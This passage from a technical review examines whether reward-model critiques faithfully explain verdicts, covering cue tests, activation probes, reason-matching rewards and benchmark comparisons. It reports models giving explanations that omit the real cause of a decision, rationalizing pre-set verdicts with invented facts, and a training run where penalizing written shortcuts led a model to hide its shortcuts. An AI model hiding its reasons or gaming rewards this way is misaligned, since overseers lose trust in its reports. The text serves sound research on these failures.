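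Proof-Before-Preference did much better, and ties do not fully explain why. It rated 82% to 94% of blind pairs equal, which left few preferences for a cue to shift, but the criteria-based judge also rated 71% to 84% equal and still changed most of its verdicts when the labels changed. Some of those changes may have come from being asked to reconsider, since models often revise an answer when questioned. A control that asked again without new labels would have shown whether they did.

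Other numbers in the study are weaker evidence. One measure is the share of all movement in verdicts that went towards the side the labels favoured. For the plain judge, it was 1.00 in the Truth condition for all five models, but about 0 in the Flip condition. The two conditions differ only in which paraphrase carries which label, so a real preference for a label should appear in both. A judge that drifted towards the same summary whatever its label would produce this pattern. The measure also ignores the size of the shift, so a shift of one percentage point scores 1.00 if all of it is towards the favoured side.

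The finding that explanations change even when verdicts do not is also doubtful. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations with and without labels. By their formula, the texts would need a cosine similarity of about −0.5 or lower, which is very unlikely for two explanations of the same choice. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure they also define. They report no confidence intervals. They describe stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

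A cue that a critique never mentions can still act through the critique. Suppose that a date label makes a judge look harder for faults in the older email. It finds real faults, writes them down, and reaches its verdict because of them. Changing a cue turns the case x into x′, and the change in the probability of a verdict v splits exactly into two parts:

P(v | x′) − P(v | x) = Σ_c [P(c | x′) − P(c | x)] P(v | x′, c) + Σ_c P(c | x) [P(v | x′, c) − P(v | x, c)]

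The first sum is the part that comes from writing different critiques. The second is the part that bypasses them. Suppose that a reward model writes only two critiques of the emails, one about length and one about tone, and that someone swaps their date labels:

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the length critique | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Probability of B after the length critique | 0.95 | 0.85 |
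| Probability of the tone critique | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Probability of B after the tone critique | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The overall probability of B falls from 0.695 to 0.45. The change in critiques accounts for 0.16 of this 0.245 drop, and the direct effect accounts for 0.085. Neither critique mentions a date. A cue test that measures only the total shift cannot separate the two effects. To measure the direct effect, a researcher would keep each critique as written, change only the label, and record the new probability of the verdict.

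A developer could close the direct route completely by having a second model choose an email using only the critique. The verdict would then depend on the critique as strictly as a weighted sum depends on its scores. But a label could still influence which faults the first model looked for, and the second model could not consider any fact missing from the critique.

Asking a model afterwards does not reliably reveal a hidden influence. When Hao and colleagues asked their models why Einstein was missing from the list, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the inserted reason 5% of the time if it was extreme and 35% if it was mild. The smaller Qwen model did so 1% and 14% of the time, and the larger one 18% and 71%. Otherwise the models gave unrelated reasons, such as covering a diversity of fields. In these cases the written reasoning contained the cause, but the later explanation omitted it. If a reward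 model reasons privately and then writes a summary for the user, the private reasoning is therefore better evidence than the summary.

### What a judge's internal states contain

The direct route is easiest to study in judges that write nothing before their verdict. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) examined 50 open judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is below chance, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the human label from each judge's internal activations, and the probes reached 84.6%.

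Much of that figure could come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. When the researchers removed the influence of length, position, formatting and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the judges' activations held information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

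Mukherjee and Sitaram read each verdict from the model's probabilities at a single position, apparently with no critique before it, so the result cannot show that judges know the right answer and write something else, or that a critique failed to convey what the judge knew. Writing a critique first might even have brought the missing information into the verdict. The probes had also learned from human labels what to look for, which the judges had not. The paper establishes that the information can be decoded from the activations and that changing the activations changes the verdict. It treats whether the judge used the decoded information to decide as a separate question, which it leaves open.

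The probes' advantage was also far from general. Across eight benchmarks, they gained most where length alone predicted the human label. On JudgeBench, where length hardly predicts the label, a simpler version of the probe scored 54.0%, compared with 51.6% for the raw verdicts. Reading the activations did not help on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

In 41 of the judges, the researchers replaced activations with those from a run in which the two answers had swapped places. The replacement typically began to reverse the verdict a little over halfway through the network's layers. Disabling a few components that carried position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, while disabling random components reduced it by about 3%. The order of the answers can therefore influence a verdict without acting through any written reason. Adding a critique would not remove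 the components that carry this bias, although the critique might influence the verdict more strongly than they do.

### Critiques that are necessary but incomplete

Some verdicts still depend on the critique, because they require steps that a model cannot reliably carry out without writing them down. To reject the solution that charged $8 for two services, a judge has to work out that the correct total is $16, and a written calculation gives it that number to compare. The same critique could leave out a preference for the first answer or for a confident tone that also affected the verdict. A cue test that shows such an omission therefore does not contradict a removal test that shows the verdict depended on the critique.

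A critique can still affect the verdict when the model forms a preference before writing it. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studies fact-checking by LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA usually settled on a verdict within the first few passes, before it had written most of the justification. When the researchers fixed a wrong verdict in advance, the model argued for it in half of the cases, using faulty logic (37%) or invented facts (13%). When they supplied those corrupted justifications and left only the verdict blank, the verdict depended strongly on them. The early verdict thus shaped the justification, which then helped reinforce the verdict. An ordinary generative reward model might behave similarly if it formed a preference while reading the answers, but the experiment does not test that.

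How far to trust a critique therefore depends on the case. If the verdict depends on a calculation or a count, the written steps are more likely to have mattered. If it depends on taste, the model could have chosen without them, and a label that the critique doesn't mention could more easily have affected the choice. A developer can get a rough indication for each case by also asking for an immediate verdict, which takes only a few extra tokens. If the reward model picks email A at once but B after counting the words, the written text probably changed its choice. The count is a likely reason, which the developer could test by editing it. If the model picks B both times, the critique may still have made B more certain, but the model did not need it to choose B.

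## Correct verdicts with reasons people would reject

A critique can influence its verdict and still give poor reasons. Suppose a reward model picks email B because it includes the customer's home address, which makes it look specific, while the labeller picked B for keeping to 100 words. The verdict matches the label, so outcome-only training makes this critique more likely, although most people would reject its reason.

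### Why poor critiques so often earn the reward

In mathematics, bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer, because a mistake in a long calculation could produce many different numbers. But a choice between two emails has only two outcomes, so a model that guesses is right half the time.

Suppose that half of a reward model's critiques are sound, and that sound critiques lead to the right verdict 95% of the time and unsound ones 60%. If critiques are rewarded for correct verdicts, then out of 1,000 critiques, 475 sound and 300 unsound ones are rewarded, so 39% of the rewarded critiques are unsound. If the same figures applied to solutions to a mathematics problem, except that unsound reasoning succeeded only 2% of the time, 10 unsound solutions would be rewarded alongside 475 sound ones.

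*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, from January 2026, reports that correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning on mathematics problems, but often did on HelpSteer3, a collection of preference pairs with written human reviews. For HelpSteer3, the paper counts a critique as flawed if it has too little in common with the human review. By this standard, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a small version of RM-R1.

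Some of these critiques are false, and others are true but trivial. In one example, a user asks what caused the French Revolution. The reward model rates both answers as factually correct and prefers the one with the better structure. The human reviewer prefers the same answer, but because the other contains historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on a weak king.

The study also found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. This is nearly true by definition, because a critique in favor of one answer will rarely resemble a review in favor of the other.

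### Counting the reasons that match

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, from February 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues measure agreement with human reasons more finely. GPT-5 splits expert reviews from HelpSteer3 into separate reasons, dropping generic remarks and repetitions, and the researchers keep the cases with three to seven reasons. The reward model must list its reasons in order of importance before it gives a verdict. Another language model then compares every human reason i with every model reason j and gives the pair a score s_ij from 0 to 1. A model reason that names the same problem with the same evidence scores 1, and a vague one scores 0.

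Each reason may appear in only one match. Without this rule, a broad complaint such as "A ignores what the user asked for" could earn credit for a broken word limit and a missing product name at once. The total S for a case is the largest sum of scores that any such one-to-one matching can reach. Dividing S by the number of human reasons gives the share of them that the model found, and the final measure is the average over all N cases:

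match = (1/N) Σ S / (number of human reasons)

Suppose the labeller of the two emails gave three reasons: A breaks the word limit, B still covers the apology and the refund, and B has the wrong date. The reward model's list contains "A runs to 160 words" (a full match, scored 1), "B mentions a refund" (a partial match, scored 0.5) and "B is more direct" (no match, scored 0). S is 1.5, and the result for this case is 0.5. In the earlier "Tips" advertisements example, o3 scores 0.75 and o3-mini scores 0.

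The measure is a form of recall, so extra reasons don't lower a model's score. To stop models from listing every possible reason, the researchers limit each list to five. A model can therefore score at most 5/7, or about 0.71, on a case with seven human reasons.

The best scores among 19 language models were only around 0.4. Models with similar label accuracy could score very differently. For example, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3. Two different grading models produced nearly identical scores.

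### How critiques change under outcome-only training

Wang and colleagues then trained generative reward models with GRPO in two ways, changing only the reward. One reward depended on the verdict alone, and the other also required good reasons.

| | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with human reasons, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
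| Match with human reasons, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Both versions learned to choose the right answer equally well during training, so their verdicts did not show that their critiques were diverging. The gain was large on HelpSteer3 but close to zero on creative writing, where different people had written the reasons. The model may therefore have partly learned the habits of HelpSteer3's reviewers.

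The last row of the table counts statements such as "B is clear and well organized", which may be true of B but give no reason to choose it if A is just as clear. Purely stylistic reasons and reasons that nobody could check also became more common under outcome-only training. Wang and colleagues explain that careful checking takes a lot of work and hardly raises the reward, so the model replaces it with easier cues. They also suggest that the model often picks a winner first and then praises it. The counts can't establish this because they cover only the written text, and the model may have compared the answers without writing the comparison down.

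Lai and colleagues, who published R-Align in the same month, found that the reasons behind correct verdicts got worse in one of their two models. They count a correct verdict as unsound if it lacks the decisive reason from a reference critique. On HelpSteer3, outcome-only training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's label accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the unsound share of its correct verdicts also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the unsound share hardly changed (45.8% to 44.6%). They say that optimizing for correct verdicts encourages superficial shortcuts, an explanation that fits the larger model's results better than the smaller one's.

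Training on human critiques also changes the wording of a model's critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares a model that learned from verdicts alone with one that also learned from human critiques. On the same data, the first used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, and the second used 4,436. The first relied more on words like "comprehensive" and "clear", and the second on words like "incorrect" and "unusable". A critique that calls an answer incorrect may itself be wrong, but it gives readers a definite claim to check.

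### Ways to reward the reasons

Wang and colleagues reward reasons by average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list:

R_reasons = (sum of the precision at each matching position) / (number of human reasons)

The precision at a position is the share of reasons up to that point that match. If the labeller gave three reasons and the first and third items on the model's list match, the precisions at those positions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the reward is (1/1 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.56. If the same two matches came third and fourth, the reward would be (1/3 + 2/4) / 3 = 0.28. Poor reasons after the last match don't lower the reward.

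The total reward is this number if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the model wrote reasons that earned a high reward but gave verdicts that contradicted them, because the reward didn't depend on whether the two agreed.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a coarser reward in its method, RM-NLHF. A language model extracts the core arguments from the human critique and the reward model's critique, then calculates an F1 score. This score combines recall, the share of the human arguments that the reward model found, with the share of the reward model's arguments that match a human one. If F1 exceeds 0.5 and the verdict is right, the critique receives a bonus on top of the reward for the verdict. The researchers avoided using recall alone because it tends to let a model exploit the reward by listing many arguments,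 which will match more human ones by chance.

Most preference data have no human critiques, so RM-NLHF trains a second reward model, called a MetaRM, on the pairs that have them. The MetaRM learns to predict the reward a critique would have received, and RM-NLHF uses these predictions for the other pairs. It keeps updating the MetaRM throughout training because the critiques being graded keep changing.

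The reward for critiques improved accuracy less than the paper reports. The paper gives an average of 64.8% for the seven-billion-parameter version, but the seven benchmark scores average 63.4%. Training without the reward reached 61.6%, so the reward added 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

EnGRICH, from October 2026, first writes down what a good critique of the case should mention. Li and colleagues trained one model to list these key points from the prompt and the two answers, and another to mark each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated in a given critique. If m is the number covered, u the number missing and e the number misstated, the critique's quality is

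q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Take the critique of the emails that reports A's warmth and excessive length but wrongly credits B with the new delivery date. Suppose that the key points are the word limit, the tone, the wrong date and the home address. The critique covers the first two, misstates the third and omits the fourth, so m = 2, u = 1 and e = 1:

q = 4 / (4 + 1 + 2) = 0.57

If the critique had left out the date instead of misstating it, q would be 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. An error lowers q more than an omission does, which favors leaving out uncertain claims. But the formula counts key points rather than the critique's statements. If the critique also falsely claimed that B offered a discount voucher, and no key point concerned vouchers, q would not change.

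EnGRICH also uses the key points when every sampled verdict on a pair is wrong, which normally gives GRPO no training signal. The reward model gets a list of what one of its critiques missed or misstated and tries again, without being told which answer people preferred. If the new verdict is right, it replaces the old one in training.

### A comparison with unequal data

Li and colleagues trained models by all of these methods and tested them on seven benchmarks. The average label accuracies were:

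| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' reward for reasons | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Wang and colleagues' method did no better than outcome-only training here. In the original study, it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9%. The amount of data may explain the difference. The method needs a human critique for every pair, so Li and colleagues could train it on only 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs, while outcome-only training used all 60,000. Each method went through its data once. In the original study, both versions trained on the same pairs.

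Another result suggests that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. Li and colleagues trained a version of EnGRICH on all 60,000 pairs but used its key points only on the 12,000 with human critiques. For Gemma, this version averages 67.4% across seven scores, the same as outcome-only training. RM-NLHF reports an even worse result from rewarding critiques on some pairs and only verdicts on the rest, and attributes it to conflicting reward signals. Human critiques for a fifth of the data therefore seem to improve accuracy little unless a method can extend them to the other pairs.

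EnGRICH improved the critiques. With Gemma, 17.1% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with unreliable critiques, compared with 25.8% for a version without the reward for critique quality. GPT-5.5 graded the critiques by comparing their main arguments with those made by humans.

### Whether sound reasons produce better language models

A language model trained with a reward model usually receives only the verdict. Lai and colleagues' experiments gave it +1 if the reward model preferred its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise, and made no further use of the critique. Sound reasons can therefore help only if they accompany better verdicts on the new answers the language model produces.

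In an example from the R-Align paper, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer sympathizes and offers advice in a bulleted list, and the other lectures about the part of the brain involved in anxiety. The reward model rightly prefers the first, but gives the list format as its reason. The bad reason does no harm on this pair, but during training the language model might produce a cold lecture in bullet points, and a reward model that really does judge by format would reward it.

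Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that matched HelpSteer3's labels about equally often, RRM-32B (74.7%) and Qwen3-14B (74.1%). RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B for 40.0%. They then used each one to train a copy of the same language model. Both copies' rewards rose steadily, but on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The two reward models also differ in size and training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of their reasons.

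The paper's fidelity score is the share of all cases in which the verdict is correct and the reason is sound. On HelpSteer3, this score had a correlation of 0.947 with the average quality of the trained language models, compared with only 0.366 for label accuracy.

Those correlations rest on about seven reward models. Without RRM-32B, the published averages give correlations of about 0.90 for the fidelity score and 0.81 for label accuracy. The remaining six models are also closely related, as they are two Qwen3 models and two trained versions of each. The fidelity score may well be the better predictor, but the evidence that label accuracy is a poor one comes largely from RRM-32B.

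Another weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference critiques and decided which other critiques matched them. For HelpSteer3, it combined reviews from up to three people, but for the other two benchmarks it had only the label and produced reasons to justify it. Gemini's own critiques scored best, with unsound reasons for only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Lai and colleagues asked people to grade 53 of Qwen3-14B's critiques against the references, and Gemini's decisions agreed well with the human grades (an F1 score of 0.90). This supports the matching step but doesn't show whether the references gave the right reasons.

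R-Align rewards a correct verdict only if its reason is also sound. The 14-billion-parameter reward model trained this way gave unsound reasons for 29.2% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, and the language model that learned from it averaged 61.7% on eight tests. The average was 59.4% with the outcome-only version and 59.1% with the untrained reward model, even though the untrained model's reasons were sound more often than the outcome-only version's. So a reward model with sounder reasons did not always produce a better language model.

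The other studies also report gains, but of very different sizes:

- **Wang and colleagues.** The language model trained with their reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for outcome-only training. On hard general prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.
- **RM-NLHF.** Four judge models preferred the resulting language model's answers in 52.3% of comparisons and those of the outcome-only version in 39.4%, with ties making up the rest.
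- **EnGRICH.** The resulting language model scored 21.4% on creative writing, compared with 19.2% for outcome-only training, 18.9% for the method of Wang and colleagues and 19.7% for RM-NLHF.

In the EnGRICH comparison, the two older methods had almost no advantage over outcome-only training. The reward models with better reasons also tended to have higher label accuracy, so some of the gains could come from more accurate verdicts rather than better reasons. A cleaner experiment would compare reward models of equal size and accuracy that differ only in how often their reasons are sound.

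### One verdict can have several good reasons

All of these measures treat a difference from the reference as a fault, but two people can choose the same answer for different but equally good reasons. One labeller might reject email A for its length, and another might prefer B because a busy customer can find the refund faster. A critique that gave the second reason would score 0 against the first labeller's review.

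The advertising example is open to the same objection. The user asked only for a "count limit 100", which the expert took to mean characters. If it meant words, both answers obeyed it. Wang and colleagues collected reasons from three annotators for each of 350 creative-writing cases and kept only the 207 on which the annotators agreed. This makes the measurement cleaner, but it removes many of the cases where more than one view was reasonable.

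*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' judgments with clinicians' annotations on whether chatbot answers to patients' questions left out important information. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same core omission in only 24.6% of cases and raised entirely different concerns in 30.2%.

In one case, the clinician objected that the answer failed to warn against weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen. The model's stated reason was that the answer did not say when to seek help or mention conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that make exercise unsafe in pregnancy. Both omissions seem worth mentioning, and the two reasons are compatible.

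The study gives limited support to the idea that models and clinicians notice different but equally important things. The models could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones, scoring between 0.49 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some called nearly everything incomplete, so they would often have agreed with a clinician by accident. When a model called an answer incomplete and the clinician did not, the model had usually flagged a gap that the clinician would not have considered essential. Knowing how often two clinicians name the same omission would also help in interpreting the 24.6%.

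Lai and colleagues acknowledge the objection but argue that it matters little in practice, because strong models from different companies usually gave the reference reason. With extended reasoning, the unsound share on HelpSteer3 was 11.7% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each pair had many equally good reasons, these models should have disagreed with the reference more often. This reply is reasonable, but a model wrote the reference, and language models may resemble one another more than they resemble people.

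This high agreement is compatible with the finding of Wang and colleagues that even the best models match only about 40% of human reasons, because the two studies measure different things. Lai and colleagues require the decisive reason, while Wang and colleagues count every reason the expert gave. The best models seem to find the main reason in most cases but miss many of the secondary ones.

The graders may also be too strict. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares a model's judgments with people's on whether explanations were well grounded. People accepted 238 of the 247 explanations that the model accepted, but in 33 of the 42 disagreements, the model rejected an explanation that most people accepted. If graders of reward models are too strict in the same way, the published shares of unsound reasons are somewhat too high.

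Another approach is to accept any good reason. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), the grader has no reference critique and decides whether the critique of a correct verdict names at least one specific, substantive difference between the answers. This treats the two labellers of the emails equally. But the grader must not count surface properties such as conciseness. Length is a substantive reason when an email has a strict word limit, so a careless grader could reject the best reason for the verdict.

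Grading critiques without a reference is also harder. The RM-NLHF paper labelled 49 critiques as correct or flawed and tested how well language models could reproduce the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 right when it judged the critiques directly and 45 right when it compared their core arguments with those in human reviews. GPT-4o-mini got 13 and 36 right. The sample is small, and it favours the comparison method if the labellers relied on the same reviews. Still, a weak grader clearly benefits from seeing human reviews.

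### Human-like reasons are not necessarily faithful

A reward for human-like reasons can change a reward model in two ways. The model that prefers email B because it contains an address might start to check the word limit and decide on that basis, or it might keep preferring emails with addresses and learn to write about the word limit. It earns the full reward in both cases because it picks B and cites the right reason.

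The two models would give different verdicts only on other pairs, such as one where the email with the address also breaks the length limit. Rewarding the verdict would then favour the model that checks the length, but outcome-only training provides the same incentive. Rewarding reasons adds an incentive to change the text, which the model can do without changing how it decides. In the failed attempt to reward reasons alone, for example, the model wrote human-like reasons but gave verdicts that contradicted them.

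*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related problem in a Gemini training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The 61% fall therefore overstated any improvement in the model's behaviour. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

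The accident is at most indirect evidence about reward models, because Gemini was carrying out tasks rather than judging answers, and a penalty for one kind of statement differs from a reward for matching a person's reasons. But both directly influence what a model writes. A reward model trained this way could learn to omit a reason reviewers would reject, such as a preference for whichever answer came first, and cite one they like.

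RM-NLHF grades only the critique, not the longer reasoning that may come before it. This gives the reasoning only a little protection, because in GRPO a reward for the critique also reinforces the reasoning before it.

There is some evidence that rewarding reasons improves how reward models reach their verdicts as well as changing the text they write. Wang and colleagues' models became more accurate on benchmarks not used in training, which a change in wording alone would not explain. The gain in accuracy does not show that the new critiques describe what improved, since a model could judge better for reasons it still leaves out. Testing this would require editing experiments like those described earlier.

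## Accuracy on reward benchmarks

An explanation is of little use to developers if the verdicts that come with it are often wrong. Developers compare reward models on benchmarks, which are collections of prompts whose answers already carry labels. Four benchmarks recur in comparisons of attribute scores and critiques:

| Benchmark | What a reward model must do | Size | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
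| RewardBench | Pick the better of two answers in chat, trick questions, safety, and reasoning and code | 2,985 pairs | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the one good answer out of four on factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and relevance, and handle questions with several right answers | 1,865 prompts | 25% |
| RM-Bench | Notice small errors in chat, mathematics, code and safety, even when an answer's style is misleading | about 4,000 cases | 50% |
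| JudgeBench | Pick the correct answer to hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | 350 pairs | 25% or 50% |

*RewardBench* (2024) is the oldest of the four, and it became easy within months. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* reports that by October 2024 the two leading models chose correctly in 86% to 98% of cases in every category. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) therefore built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, on which models score about 20 points lower. In its test of precise instructions, they added a constraint, such as a banned letter, to each prompt and used a program to find one answer that obeyed it and three that did not. They also checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not spoiled the answer, so email B, with its wrong delivery date, would probably not have qualified as the correct answer.

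The Ties part of RewardBench 2 uses prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and by more than the right answers' scores differ from each other.

The chance level on JudgeBench depends on whether a model compares the two answers or scores each one separately. Whitehouse and colleagues count a verdict as correct only if the model picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that compares the answers and guesses at random each time would be correct on 25% of pairs. A model that scores each answer separately gives the same verdict in both orders, so random scores would be correct on 50%. With only 350 pairs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better.

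### Whether attribute scores cost accuracy

ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model that produces attribute scores, was more accurate on RewardBench than the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone, scoring 89.0 compared with 83.6. In the same table, Wang, Xiong and colleagues list 85.7 for a separate model of the same size that reads both answers together.

| RewardBench category | Bradley-Terry model | ArmoRM |
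|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Trick questions | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning and code | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older data sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |

ArmoRM's developers left the backbone unchanged, so its internal states must already have contained the information behind these gains, and the old scoring layer failed to use it. But the developers did not report results for a new scalar layer trained on the same data as ArmoRM's new parts, so the gain may come from the data rather than from the attributes.

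NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward models, which also score attributes, did well in the same table, scoring 89.3 with 340 billion parameters and 86.3 with 70 billion. These scores somewhat overstate the models' accuracy because NVIDIA tuned the attribute weights on RewardBench itself.

A later benchmark, PPE, allows a comparison with critiques. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced it after finding that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results in training. One part of PPE contains people's choices between chatbot answers, and the other contains pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) reported overall scores of 60.9 for ArmoRM and 59.8 for J1, their own 8B critique-writing model. The two models have about the same number of parameters, but ArmoRM was trained on about a million pairs and J1 on 22,000.

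ArmoRM compares better with J1 if a verdict has to be right in both orders of the two answers. On the objective part of PPE, this rule lowers the accuracy of J1's 8B model from 59.2% to 39.1% and that of its 70B model from 72.9% to 61.2%. ArmoRM scores each answer on its own, so it stays at 61.2% in either order, matching J1's 70B model, which is almost nine times its size. The rule is harsh, since a developer could run J1 in both orders and average the results. But a developer who runs it only once gets many verdicts that depend on which answer came first.

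RewardBench 2 gives a more recent picture. Malik and colleagues do not sort their models by kind of explanation, but at least two of the leading ones, QRM and URM, predict ratings on several attributes before combining them. A third, SARM, uses components that its developers found first and named afterwards. Each can be set beside scalar models of similar size:

| Model with separate components | Score | Scalar model of similar size | Score |
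|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 |
| Llama-SARM-4B | 73.8 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 |

These differences are all under one point, so splitting the score into parts seems to have barely reduced accuracy. However, a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest score in the table, 84.1. It scored ten points more than URM and eleven more than the earlier Skywork model in the second row, although all three are Llama 3.1 models of the same size. Training evidently matters much more here than whether the score has named parts.

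There is little evidence from 2026. Two papers from that year, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and EnGRICH, compare many recent generative reward models, but neither lists ArmoRM, a HelpSteer2 model, QRM or URM. Multi-Head ProbeRM, which weights five attributes equally, appeared in November 2026, after both papers. Attribute models have kept up with scalar models of their own generation, but how they compare with the newest generative models is still unknown.

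### The gap on RM-Bench

The case for critiques looks strong at first. In February 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues published a table in which two scalar models score about 70 on RM-Bench, while nine of the eleven trained generative models score between 82 and 88. The other two score 81.5 and 73.1. The scores by subject show where the gap comes from:

| Model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Overall |
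|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 71.8 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 94.3 | 70.5 |
| RM-R1, 32B (generative) | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, verdict rewarded (generative) | 68.7 | 95.9 | 81.3 | 93.6 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, verdict and reasons rewarded (generative) | 74.9 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 87.1 |

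Mathematics and code account for 96% of the difference in accuracy between the larger scalar model and the best generative one. The generative model leads by only three points on chat and is slightly behind on safety. The version trained on verdicts alone does worse on chat than either scalar model.

This is the pattern to expect if critiques help mainly with verdicts that depend on a calculation, and much less with matters of taste.

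But the models in the table differ in much more than whether they write. The scalar models date from 2024 and are built on older language models, and the base model alone can make a large difference in mathematics. Malik and colleagues trained scalar reward models on several base models and found that those built on the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 judged mathematics better than even 70B models built on Llama. Most of the generative models in the February table are Qwen models, and some had also learned from the written reasoning of stronger models.

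Comparing the 8B version of J1 with the smaller Skywork model gives a rough check, because both started from Llama 3.1 8B. Whitehouse and colleagues report 73.4 for J1 on RM-Bench, only 3.3 points above Skywork's 70.1. The scores come from different papers and the models had different training data, but such a small difference suggests that critiques explain only part of the gap of 13 to 17 points. The figures in Li and colleagues' EnGRICH paper suggest the same. Qwen3-4B, a small model with no training as a judge, scores 69.9 on RM-Bench when it writes critiques, about the same as the 27B scalar model from 2024.

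The training data also differ. GRAM-R², one of the generative models, was trained on more than a million examples of preferences and reasoning, while Whitehouse and colleagues list 80,000 training pairs for the larger Skywork model.

The February table also leaves out the strongest scalar model of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2 had already led the RewardBench 2 table, ahead of several much larger language models acting as judges:

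| RewardBench 2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Relevance | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Gemini led only in mathematics, but by 12 points. Claude Opus 4, another large commercial model, averaged 76.5. In these results from the 2025 paper, Skywork outperformed the commercial judges of the time on most of these tasks with only eight billion parameters and no written reasoning, though newer judges may well have overtaken it since. Its accuracy does not show that it scored answers for good reasons, and the same model gave higher scores to answers with invented details.

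Later RewardBench 2 results are hard to add to this table. The best of the six open reward models that Li and colleagues list for reference in October 2026 scores 72.7, well below Skywork's 84.1, but research teams do not all run the benchmark the same way. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out Ties and sets aside 100 cases from each of the other five parts, which leaves 60 prompts for precise instructions. Removing Ties alone would move Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the leading model, from sixth place to third in the ranking by Malik and colleagues.

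### The same backbone with and without critiques

A fairer test starts with the same language model and the same preference pairs, and trains two reward models, only one of which writes a critique before scoring. Ankner and colleagues did this for Critique-out-Loud with 8B and 70B Llama 3 models. They tuned the training settings for both kinds of reward model and trained each one twice. Critiques raised the average RewardBench score by 4.65 points for the 8B model and 5.84 points for the 70B model, with gains in every category. On chat and safety, the 8B model with critiques scored higher than the 70B model without them.

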